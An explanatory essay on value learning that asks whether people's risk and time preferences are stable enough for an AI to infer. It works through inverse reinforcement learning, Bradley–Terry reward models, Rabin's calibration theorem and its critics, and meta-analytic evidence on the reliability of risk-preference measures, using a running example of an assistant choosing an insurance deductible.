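# Are Human Risk and Time Preferences Stable Enough to Serve as Value Learning Targets?

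## What would a machine be learning if it learned someone's attitude to risk and delay?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from their behaviour or feedback, so that a machine can act on it. It is a branch of AI alignment, which is research on making artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values and intentions. Researchers usually work on the assumption that the behaviour reflects a settled preference, one that existed before anyone measured it and will still hold when the machine acts. Behavioural economists and psychologists have tested that assumption for decades in two areas where choices are easy to express as numbers. These are risk preference, roughly how much a person will give up to avoid uncertainty, and time preference, how much a person will give up to avoid waiting.

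Alignment researchers often don't make clear what they mean by the values they hope to learn. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that some didn't define value alignment at all, while the definitions in the rest were diverse and often shallow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) annotated 94 papers and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Economics has exact definitions for attitudes to risk and delay, at least, and a household example shows what they are for.

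### A deductible and a savings rate

Suppose a user asks an assistant program that manages their money to choose the deductible on their home insurance and the share of their salary to put into a retirement account. (A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything; a lower one means a higher premium.) The assistant has no record of this user buying insurance or saving for retirement, only a year of small purchases.

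One of them is an $80 pair of headphones. The user added a $12 warranty. If one pair in ten breaks during the warranty, the average loss is $8, so the user paid an extra $4 to avoid the risk. The user also paid $6 to get the headphones four days sooner.

Suppose the policy with a $250 deductible costs $100 a year more than the policy with a $1,000 deductible, and the household has a one-in-twenty chance of a claim in any year. The lower deductible then saves $750 about once in twenty years, or $37.50 a year on average. Whether it is worth the extra $100 depends on how much the user dislikes risk. *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (Sydnor, 2010) found that most buyers of home insurance chose low deductibles at a cost well above the expected value. The savings rate depends in the same way on how much less the user cares about money in thirty years than about money today, so the assistant needs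 a number for each preference.

The purchase history contains no examples of either decision, so a program that only imitated past behaviour would have nothing to copy. The stakes rise from a few dollars to hundreds or thousands, the delays grow from days to decades, and buying a warranty at a checkout is a different sort of occasion from renewing insurance. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this lack of examples as a reason for inferring preferences instead of summarising habits. Their example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated Danish consumers' preferences for cars under the high tax, then computed how the market would look under other rates. The method works only if preferences stay the same when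 the tax changes, and the assistant likewise needs a person's preferences to stay the same from small purchases to these larger decisions.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the assistant's task. Each of 267 subjects chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent given only the 13 choices correctly predicted 74% of the same subject's choices in 13 new pairs, compared with 71% for an agent given only the written instructions. Two observed choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as it did from the instructions. Guessing would get 50%, so the choices did carry information about the person, though a quarter of the predictions still failed. The test also required very little extrapolation, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, with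 stakes ten times higher in just two of them, and the whole session took 27 minutes on average. The assistant has to extrapolate much further, from choices about headphones to choices about a house.

*From Information to Delegation* (2026) found that people in the US and India overwhelmingly use AI to inform and shape their financial decisions, and almost never let it make those decisions autonomously. But an AI still needs the same two numbers, one for risk and one for delay, to give advice.

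### From choices to a reward function

Two families of methods turn a person's choices into a reward function, which gives each outcome a number based on how much the person wants it.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the machine finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most reward. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example closer to the assistant's position, in which a marketing analyst recovers preferences from purchase histories to predict how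 customers will respond to a new offer.

To get from behaviour to reward, an IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how a person's reward function turns into choices. Without one the problem has no answer, since, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows, any reward function at all can fit the behaviour. A very common choice is Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in essentially this form:

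P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ on offer. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to take the best option. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the rule as "a form of noisy optimality". This is fair, because the person makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they would lose more reward. The rule fits poorly when the person is still learning how to act well, as someone who has bought only one insurance policy probably is. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that IRL assumes the person is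 approximately optimal, which is a serious limitation in such cases.

Reward modelling works from feedback. People see two outcomes, or two answers from a chatbot, and say which they prefer. A learned function, the reward model, then scores outcomes so that the scores predict these comparisons. Developers of language models rely on this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define as follows:

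P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Because only differences matter, adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. It also notes that the Bradley–Terry model does not imply that human values are literally single numbers.

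For a choice between two options, dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann rule by its numerator gives the Bradley–Terry formula, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores.

Both formulas treat inconsistent choices the same way, regardless of their cause. Suppose a user, asked a hundred times, takes the low deductible 73 times and the high one 27 times. The formula turns that record into a score difference of about 1, a mild preference for the low deductible. The score would be the same whether the 27 contrary answers were slips, all came from months when money was tight, or all came when the question was worded differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the standard procedure assumes both that each person has a preference about the item and that the comparison task validly captures it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026)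 makes a similar complaint about alignment in general, which it says typically treats preferences as stable and well-defined enough to infer and then optimise.

### Curvature and discounting

What should r be, if the options are gambles or delayed payments? For gambles the classical answer is expected utility. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, identifies it as the quantity that people maximise in theories of risky choice. Utility, written u(x), is how much a sum of money x is worth to the person, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

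EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

Risk aversion follows from the shape of u. If a person's utility is the square root of the money they receive, then $100 has utility 10, $25 has utility 5 and nothing has utility 0. This curve is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A coin toss for $100 or nothing pays $50 on average. Its expected utility is half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5, the same as the utility of a sure $25. So $25 is the person's certainty equivalent, the sure sum they value as highly as the gamble, and they would swap the toss for anything above it. If u were a straight line, the certainty equivalent would be $50.

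If the assistant assumes that utility has the form x^a, the exponent a fully describes the user's attitude to risk, so learning that attitude means estimating a. A value of 1 means the user is indifferent to risk, and 0.5 is the square-root case just described.

For delay, the machine would learn the discount function, which is the weight a reward receives according to how long it is delayed. In the exponential form, a reward t periods away has weight δ^t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, and a stream of rewards is worth the sum of δ^t · u(x_t) over all periods. If δ is 0.97 a year, utility received in ten years counts for about 74% as much as the same utility now, and utility received in thirty years for about 40%. IRL usually assumes this form. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the standard Boltzmann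 model with exponential discounting and a fixed δ.

With these definitions, the assistant can estimate how much the user discounts the future. Suppose the headphones are worth exactly $80 to the user and utility is proportional to money at this scale. Paying $6 to avoid a four-day wait then implies that δ⁴ is at most 74/80, or 0.925, so δ is at most 0.981 a day. Over a year, the discount factor compounds to less than 0.001, which would make $1,000 next year worth at most about 81 cents today and the right savings rate zero. Hardly anyone would draw that conclusion about a real user. The user may have had a flight on the third day, or impatience about parcels may have little to do with planning for old age. The assistant can't tell which from the formula alone. It also needs an assumption about which features of the user carry over from one choice to another.

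### Four things "stable" can mean

The obvious assumption is that the user's a and δ are stable. That word covers at least four different properties.

Stability can mean that a preference stays the same over time. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) contrasts the perfect stability that neoclassical economic theory assumes with the psychologists' notion, which allows people to change as long as they largely keep their positions relative to one another. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) draws a comparison with intelligence, where the ranking of individuals holds up over decades even though a bad night's sleep lowers anyone's performance and reasoning declines with age. A correlation between two rounds of testing measures this rank-order stability, and Mata and colleagues report that it is higher for self-descriptions than for choices between lotteries.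 Rank-order stability may not be enough for the assistant. If a market crash made everybody more cautious by the same amount, the rankings would stay the same, but every deductible chosen using the old measurements would be too high.

Stability can also mean that different measures agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. An experimenter can offer people real lotteries or ask them to rate their own willingness to take risks. If both methods capture one underlying trait, people who take more risks in the lotteries should also rate themselves as more willing to take risks.

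Preferences may also be stable across situations, meaning that a single measure of them is related to how people behave in areas such as investing, health and driving. A preference can be stable over time without being stable in this sense. *Measuring time and risk preferences* tested two choice tasks and found that the parameters were remarkably stable over time and correlated well with people's reported financial decisions, but were largely unrelated to decisions outside finance. That might be acceptable for an assistant that handles only money, but it would not be for one that also weighed up medical treatments.

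Finally, "stable" can mean consistent, so that a single utility function fits all of a person's choices. Suppose someone prefers a sure $20 to an 80% chance of $30, but prefers a 20% chance of $30 to a 25% chance of $20. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, and under expected utility, dividing both by the same number cannot reverse a preference. Many people's preferences reverse anyway, and Ellis and Huang found that the subjects who most often showed this pattern and related ones were harder to predict, whether from their choices or from their instructions. Someone could give this same pair of answers every year for life, and so be perfectly stable over time, yet no exponent a would describe them. Slovic adds that a preference should not depend on how someone describes the options or on the method used to elicit it. If either requirement fails, he argues,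 no utility function can represent what the person is maximising.

### What might lie behind the answers

Suppose the user says in March that the low deductible is worth $100 a year and in April that it is worth $60. Or suppose the user names one figure when asked for a price and implies another when choosing between two policies. Researchers interpret such discrepancies in three broad ways.

On the fixed-parameter view, each person has lasting numbers for risk and delay, and choices are those numbers plus error. The boldest statement of this view is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), which compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains because they will be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, Stigler and Becker look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood. On their account, someone who listens to more and more good music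 has kept the same taste. Practice makes each hour of listening yield more appreciation, so the same appreciation takes less time, which they count as a lower price. The assistant needs only the weaker claim that this user's numbers stay where they are. It does not need people to be alike, and it should not follow Stigler and Becker's footnote, which argues that stable preferences, applied consistently, leave no room for time preference at all. If the user's numbers do stay put, $100 and $60 are two readings of one quantity, and further readings should scatter around it without drifting. A method of asking may be biased, but once the assistant corrects for that, prices and choices should point to the same a, and more questions bring its estimate closer to the true value.

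On the context-dependent view, people have real preferences that vary with the situation in regular ways. The user may be relaxed about headphones and careful about the house, and more careful about both in a month of layoffs. Schildberg-Hörisch proposes a view of this type, in which a person's risk preference is a distribution with a fairly stable mean and systematic variation around it that comes from age, economic shocks, emotion or stress. If the view is right, asking twice in the same circumstances should produce the same answer, give or take some noise. Changing the circumstances should shift the answer in a predictable direction, and restoring them should shift it back. A different question format may also count as a change of circumstances. The distinction between this view and the fixed-parameter view is partly a matter of definition, because a theorist can always include a circumstance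 in the utility function and then call the function fixed. But it makes a large practical difference to the assistant, which must learn how the user's caution varies with the setting. A year of purchases from one kind of setting may be little help in predicting the user's caution in others.

The constructed-preference view holds that for many choices people have no preference beforehand, and that asking helps to create one. Slovic opens with a passage by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says of his calls that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, say that measuring a preference is closer to architecture, which builds something, than to archaeology, which uncovers something already there. On this view, the user had no figure for the low deductible until asked, and made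 one from whatever the question brought to mind. The same question with the same cues may well get the same answer twice, but changing the cues can move the answer a long way, often in a direction that an experimenter can predict. The context-dependent view leads us to expect this too, but the two views differ on what the answers are evidence of. If the user constructed both figures, neither $100 nor $60 is a measurement of an earlier preference, even a poor one, and averaging a thousand such answers would give the assistant a precise estimate of how people respond to its questions.

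## Can one utility curve explain both small and large gambles?

The assistant in the insurance example has seen its user make only small choices, and now it has to make large ones. This need not matter if the user has a single utility curve, because a curve estimated from choices about headphones also applies to choices about the house. Classical expected utility theory gives each person one such curve over final wealth, meaning everything the person will own once the gamble is over, so the same curve covers an $80 loss and a $750 loss. But Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that no such curve can fit both small and large choices for someone who is noticeably cautious about small sums, because for any concave curve, even slight caution over modest stakes implies an absurd degree of caution over large ones.

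### How small refusals add up

Many people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, even though it pays $5 on average. Suppose someone would turn it down at every level of wealth and has a concave utility curve, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Let r be the utility they would lose if they lost $100 today. The proof measures all other utilities in units of r.

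The person refuses the gamble today, so the first $110 of gains adds at most r, the utility that losing $100 would remove.

Now imagine the same person $110 richer. They still refuse, so the next $110 is worth no more than the last $100 they now own. That $100 is the upper part of the $110 they have just gained. Because the curve flattens as it rises, the upper $100 carries at most 100/110, or 10/11, of the utility of the whole $110. So the second $110 is worth at most (10/11)r. Repeating the argument for someone $220 richer gives (10/11)²r, and so on without end. The terms shrink fast enough to have a finite sum:

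r + (10/11)r + (10/11)²r + … = r / (1 − 10/11) = 11r

No prize of any size can be worth more than 11r to this person.

Losses grow instead of shrinking. The first $100 costs r, by definition, and the second costs at least r, because on a concave curve a poorer person's dollars matter at least as much. For the third, imagine the person $200 poorer than today. They refuse the gamble there too, so losing another $100 must cost at least as much as gaining $110 would add. Those 110 dollars lie lower on the curve than the $100 that defined r, so dollar for dollar they are worth at least as much, and together they are worth at least 1.1r. So the third $100 costs at least 1.1r, and by concavity so does the fourth. At $400 poorer the same step multiplies the cost by 1.1 again. Ten losses of $100 cost at least

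r + r + 1.1r + 1.1r + 1.21r + 1.21r + 1.331r + 1.331r + 1.4641r + 1.4641r ≈ 12.21r

An even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize is therefore an even chance of losing at least 12.21r or gaining at most 11r. The person must refuse it even if the prize is a billion dollars. (For a $900 loss the sum is only 10.75r, so $1,000 is the first round figure at which this version of the argument works.)

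The philosopher Bengt Hansson had found the same problem in 1988, using an example that Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) retell in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*. In the example, a person at any level of wealth is indifferent between a sure gain of $1 and an even chance of $3 or nothing. One utility curve that fits this preference is u(x) = 1 − aˣ, with a about 0.618. Utility on this curve never rises above 1, and each extra dollar provides 38% of the utility the person could still gain. The person would therefore take a sure $1 over a one-in-four chance of $1 million.

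The argument doesn't require the person to refuse the gamble at every wealth level. In one of Rabin's examples, the person refuses the $100/$110 gamble only while their wealth is below $300,000. At $290,000, they would still have to refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

### What goes wrong for a learner

Suppose the assistant fits a utility curve to the user's purchase of the headphone warranty. A convenient choice is u(x) = −e^(−αx), where a higher α means more caution. With this curve, a person's wealth doesn't affect which gambles they accept. The user paid $12 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $80. The smallest α that would make this purchase worthwhile is about 0.011. With that value, the assistant would conclude that the lower deductible on the house, which saves $37.50 a year on average, is worth up to $478 a year. It would also turn down, on the user's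 behalf, a gamble with even odds of losing $64 or winning any amount, however large.

A curve fitted to large gambles also fails to explain small ones. Suppose the user has $100,000, and a square-root curve over that wealth describes their decisions about the house well. A person with that curve would pay less than a fifth of a cent above the average loss to insure the headphones, but the user paid $4 above it. A learner trained on mortgages and pensions would have to classify the warranty as a mistake. If it were trained on both kinds of choice, it would have to fit a curve that gets at least one kind badly wrong and treat the difference as noise.

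A more flexible curve wouldn't help, since the proof's only assumption about the curve is that it is concave. In *Bounding risk aversion*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026) propose a method that bounds a person's risk aversion from a finite set of choices without assuming a formula for utility. An assistant could use a method like this to avoid false precision about α. This would remove the error that comes from choosing the wrong formula, but the method stays within expected utility and still assumes that small and large choices belong on one curve.

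### Wealth or income?

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2006), object that the theorem refutes only the model that defines utility over final wealth, not expected utility theory itself. The axioms of expected utility do not require prizes to be amounts of final wealth. Prizes can also be amounts of income, meaning gains and losses, and auction theorists routinely treat them that way.

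This change blocks the proof at its second step. When we imagined the person $110 richer, we moved up the curve and learned something new about its shape. If the curve runs over income, a richer person facing the same gamble still starts at zero on the same curve, so their refusal adds nothing to what we learned from the first one. Cox and Sadiraj give an example of a curve that is straight for losses and bends gently for gains. Someone with this curve needs a possible gain of about $149 to risk losing $100 on an even chance, so they refuse the $110 gamble at any wealth. To risk losing $1,680, they need a possible gain of about $3,411, which is cautious but reasonable.

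Cox and Sadiraj (2001) pointed out in a working paper, *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, that the income model has an awkward implication. It implies that a person puts the same number of dollars into risky investments whether they are poor or rich. They therefore developed a function with two separate inputs, initial wealth and income. Wealth can affect how much risk a person takes in this model, but Rabin's argument still does not apply because the function does not add the two inputs together.

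The decision theorist Peter Wakker replies that utility of income is another name for reference dependence. Someone who values changes instead of totals has a reference point, a level from which they count gains and losses. They may value the same final wealth differently depending on where they started or how the options were described. Rabin also concluded that people do this, and he attributed the refusal to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. So Cox and Sadiraj save the axioms of expected utility by giving up the assumption that Rabin was attacking. Wakker seems right on the substance, which means the assistant has to learn the user's reference point as well as the shape of their utility curve.

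That zero can be hard to locate, as two papers by Cox and Sadiraj illustrate. Suppose a person prefers a sure sum x to an even chance of x − $100 or x + $110, whatever x is. In the working paper, Cox and Sadiraj counted x as part of the person's wealth, so the choice was the original gamble again and had no strange implications. In the later paper, they counted x as income. Each value of x then puts the refusal at a different point on the income curve, and the proof works as before. It shows that this person must also prefer $6,000 for certain to an even chance of $4,000 or any other amount, however large.

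On that second way of counting, the result covers all the expected utility models Cox and Sadiraj discuss. With a slightly more generous gamble (lose $75, gain $110), it also covers cumulative prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and distort the probabilities. Every outcome in these choices is a gain, so loss aversion can't explain why the person refuses. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether people actually take the sure sum at every x.

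### Does anyone refuse at every wealth level?

Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, accept the theorem's logic but dispute its premise. Refusing a gamble over a range of wealth implies a minimum level of risk aversion, and they argue that Rabin's examples require levels far outside those economists have measured.

The usual measure of how sharply the curve bends is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which scales the bend by the person's wealth. For a utility of the form x^a it is 1 − a, so the square-root curve has a coefficient of 0.5. A person refuses the $100/$110 gamble only while their wealth is below roughly $1,100 times their coefficient. With a coefficient of 2 they start accepting at about $2,200, and with 10, which many economists regard as high, at about $11,000. Someone with $300,000 would need a coefficient above 270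 to refuse. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano conclude that rejecting small gambles is consistent with expected utility, and that the paradox appears only for parameters with no empirical relevance.

The same arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion if wealthy people do refuse small gambles. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey by Barberis, Huang and Thaler of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million. In it, 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. At $10 million, that refusal implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 1,800. The clients are very unlikely to be that cautious about their total wealth. More likely, they didn't consider it when they answered.

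*Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) weakens the defence further by shortening the range of wealth over which the person has to refuse. If someone turns down the $100/$110 gamble over a range of just $20,000, at the bottom of that range they would also refuse to pay four cents for a one-in-100,000 chance of $10 million. If the range is $30,000, at the top of it they would refuse a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise costs $30,000. It is much more plausible that someone's attitude to a $100 bet stays the same while their savings grow by $30,000 than at all wealth levels.

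The direct test would be to change one person's wealth and observe their choices. Cox and Sadiraj point out that experimenters can't do this over the whole range of wealth, and that comparing rich people with poor people mixes up the effect of wealth with differences in taste. Harrison and colleagues ran a smaller version, based on a design by Cox and Sadiraj. They gave 590 students 28 choices between a sure sum and a lottery with a slightly higher average payoff, and varied the sure sum, which they call laboratory wealth, from $15 to $135. A student might choose between $15 and an even chance of $7 or $25, and in another choice between $135 and an even chance of $127 or $145. In both cases, the lottery pays either $8 less or $10 more than the sure sum.

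The estimated probability of taking the sure sum fell from 68% at $15 to 33% at $135, crossing 50% at around $60. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the premise of the paradox is false for this population, but they don't claim it is false for others.

Their data count against constant refusal, but they don't fit well with a curve over final wealth. An extra $120 is a small change in most students' total wealth. To produce the result, a wealth curve would have to bend sharply at each student's current wealth and be almost straight $60 higher up, even though the hundreds of students owned different amounts. A simpler explanation is that the students compared the possible loss with the sum on the screen. A loss of $8 is more than half of $15 but only a small part of $135. If so, the experiment that removes Rabin's premise also undermines the final-wealth assumption, and the assistant is no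 closer to having one curve for both headphones and houses.

An experiment with much larger sums had the opposite result. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, offered 41 German students a choice between a sure sum, ranging from €3,000 to €110,000, and an even chance of getting €100 less or €110 more. At every level, most took the sure sum. To afford this, the experimenters paid out only if they won a casino bet that had a small chance of success. Harrison and colleagues object that the students may have regarded the money as hypothetical. Neither experiment settles the matter, because the one with real money covered a range of only $120, and the one that covered the range the theorem requires used money that participants were very unlikely to receive.

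### Theories with more freedom

If expected utility over wealth fails, a learner might still assume that people judge gambles by final wealth, but relax the rest of the theory. Safra and Segal show that this doesn't help for a large class of theories. Their proof relies on the fact that smooth preferences are close to expected utility near any given gamble, much as a smooth curve is nearly straight close up. The utility curve that approximates the preferences there is called "local", and each small gamble a person refuses may involve a different one. Safra and Segal therefore add an assumption about how caution changes, either along each local curve or from one curve to another as the gambles improve. This lets them apply all the refusals to a single curve, where a calculation like Rabin's again implies absurd refusals of large gambles.

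This proof does not cover theories with a kink. In Safra and Segal's example, a person counts only half of whatever a gamble pays above its certainty equivalent. This person rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining anything under $200, but accepts an even chance of losing $10,000 or gaining a little over $20,000. The kink moves with the gamble, so there is no fixed curve along which small refusals can add up. The proof also does not cover rank-dependent utility, in which people weight an outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes.

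Mu and colleagues found a different argument that also applies to the kinked theories. Nobody's wealth is certain, because house prices, health and the stock market all create what economists call background risk. A small gamble adds to this risk. For any target level of final wealth, the $100/$110 gamble lifts a person over the target if they win and would otherwise have finished up to $110 short. It drops them below the target if they lose and would otherwise have finished less than $100 above it. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching the target whenever the person was more likely to finish in the $110 band below the target than in the $100 band above it. The lower band is 10% wider, so it is more likely unless each dollar of the upper band is, on average, at least 10% more probable than each dollar of the lower.

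If, for every level of wealth, a person is at least as likely to reach it by accepting the gamble as by rejecting it, then accepting is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept, whatever the shape of their utility curve.

The condition is that the probability density of background wealth rises by no more than about 10% over $105, the distance between the middles of the two bands. Mu and colleagues calculate how much background risk guarantees this. A standard deviation of $1,557 is enough for a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, and $1,997 is enough for a logistic distribution. For a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000, a standard deviation of $10,498 is enough if the person's wealth can't fall below zero. Without that limit, the far tails of the distribution are too thin.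 An investor with $100,000 in a stock index fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Many households with a home and a pension carry risks of this size.

At realistic levels of background risk, a theory cannot explain why people refuse small favourable gambles if it assumes that they respect stochastic dominance and take their other risks into account. Few theorists would give up dominance, and people often refuse such gambles. Mu and colleagues conclude that any theory that explains these refusals must allow for narrow framing, in which people evaluate a gamble separately from everything else they own.

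Rabin and Weizsäcker prove in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that a person who frames gambles narrowly, judging each one separately, will in some pair of simple choices pick a combination that is stochastically dominated by another available one, unless they have constant absolute risk aversion. That exception is the exponential curve that led to the strange advice about the deductible. An assistant that reproduced its user's answers one at a time could therefore leave the user with a worse spread of outcomes than was available. But if it added up all the risks first, it would accept gambles that the user consistently refuses.

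### What remains possible

The theorem rules out explaining caution about small sums by a concave utility curve over final wealth. If a person would stay cautious about small gambles across a wealth range of a few tens of thousands of dollars, no such curve fits both that caution and sensible behaviour towards large risks. Collecting more small choices won't fix the assistant's estimate.

A stable curve over gains and losses is still possible, but someone has to find the point that separates gains from losses and check that the curve holds from $80 to $750. Cox and Sadiraj's example would not explain the warranty, because it is straight for losses and so never makes insurance worth more than the average loss. A learner could also estimate caution separately for small and large stakes, but then it could infer little about the house from the year of small purchases.

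The theorem also does not show that people's preferences are unstable. Suppose someone refuses the $100/$110 gamble at 25, when they have $5,000, and again at 60, when they have $500,000. A learner that fitted a utility-of-wealth curve to each refusal would estimate a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 4.5 at 25 and at least 450 at 60. These estimates would suggest that the person had become a hundred times more cautious, even though they made the same choice both times.

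## Do measured risk attitudes last, and do different measures agree?

Researchers can avoid mistaking growing savings for growing caution by comparing people with one another. They can check whether people who are more cautious than most of their peers today still are in five years, and whether the same people score as cautious on a different test.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines data from 33 long-running surveys, with 57 samples, 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. Some of the measures are self-ratings, which psychologists call propensity measures, of how willing people are to take risks in general or in an area such as driving. Frequency measures are reports of how often people do something risky, for example how many alcoholic drinks they had last week. In behavioural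 tasks, people choose between gambles, or pump up a simulated balloon that earns more with each pump until it bursts. The headphone warranty is closest to a behavioural task, because the user chose between a small sure cost and a chance of a bigger one.

### Error and change

Two rounds of a test can correlate poorly because people changed in between, or because the test is noisy. Noise lowers the correlation as much after a day as after ten years, whereas change takes time to build up. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore calculated 74,264 correlations between rounds up to 20 years apart, and modelled how the correlation falls as the gap grows:

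r(t) = rel × [1 − change × (1 − sᵗ)]

Here r(t) is the correlation after t years, and rel, the reliability, is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. The parameter change is the share of that reliable part that depends on things that can change, and s is how much those things persist from one year to the next.

Suppose rel is 0.6, change is 0.4 and s is 0.8. The correlation is 0.60 if people retake the test immediately, 0.55 after a year and 0.44 after five years, and it levels off at 0.36. Error keeps the initial correlation below 1, and change causes the decline from 0.60. If rel is only 0.25 and the other values are the same, the correlation starts at 0.25 and levels off at 0.15.

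In the real data, Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Reliability varied widely among the frequency measures, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. It was low throughout the behavioural tasks, at 0.33 for investment and 0.21 for insurance. All three categories changed in similar ways over the years, with some drift but considerable long-term stability. So the tasks do worse mainly because they are noisier, and there is little sign that they measure something that changes faster.

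Self-ratings and frequency measures were only a little less stable than the major personality traits. Behavioural tasks were less reliable than questionnaires about people's current feelings. Self-ratings were most stable in middle age, so an assistant could rely on a 45-year-old's for longer than a 20-year-old's. These averages depend partly on which survey the data came from, which explained more of the variation in correlations (18.8%) than any other single factor.

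In this model, "error" includes moods that pass within a week as well as careless answers, because surveys months or years apart can't distinguish the two. If the user's caution really does rise and fall with the news, the model counts those changes as noise.

The correlations also miss any change that affects everyone equally, such as one caused by the market crash imagined earlier, and an assistant would struggle to notice such a change in its own user. Suppose a recession made everyone more cautious by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). If one person takes a task with a reliability of 0.25 before and after the recession, noise alone will typically move their score by about 1.2 standard deviations, enough to hide the change. Across 1,000 people, the noise in the average change shrinks to about 0.04 standard deviations, so the change would be obvious.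 After a shock, an assistant would probably do better to apply the average change that researchers find in large samples than to look for one in its user's recent choices.

### How many measurements are enough?

Suppose the user takes one behavioural task and scores one standard deviation more cautious than average, which is more cautious than 84% of people. At a reliability of 0.25, most of that difference is probably luck. The best estimate of the user's lasting level of caution is a quarter of a standard deviation above average, which is more cautious than about 60% of people.

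The standard remedy is to measure again and take the average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k comparable measurements, each with reliability ρ:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.25 and k = 12, the reliability is 3 / 3.75, or 0.8, which many psychologists consider good. Self-ratings need only three measurements to pass 0.8. Most behavioural measures already combine several choices, so the assistant would need twelve whole tasks, or far more than twelve choices.

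The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If the user does all twelve tasks on one anxious afternoon, the anxiety affects every score and averaging can't remove it. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, found some evidence of this kind of limit. When they combined several lottery tasks into one score, it was not much more reliable over six months than the separate tasks.

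But careful measurement can produce much steadier results than the 0.25 average suggests. *Measuring time and risk preferences* had 144 students in Maastricht compare each of 20 lotteries with a list of 20 sure amounts. The researchers used these answers to estimate each student's exponent a, which the assistant also needs, and how far the student distorted probabilities. Five to ten weeks later, 53 of the students repeated the task. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.77 for the exponent and 0.73 for the distortion of probabilities. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.68 for the certainty equivalents of single lotteries, so pooling answers across lotteries gave steadier measures.

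The level of caution also held steady. The median exponent among the returning students was 0.69 in the first session and 0.72 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence for a lasting parameter, at least over ten weeks and in a small group of mostly business and economics students. *The Relevance of Subjective Benefits in Risky Choice Across ten Domains* retested 226 people on choices in realistic scenarios and also found that willingness to take risks was very stable over time within each area of life.

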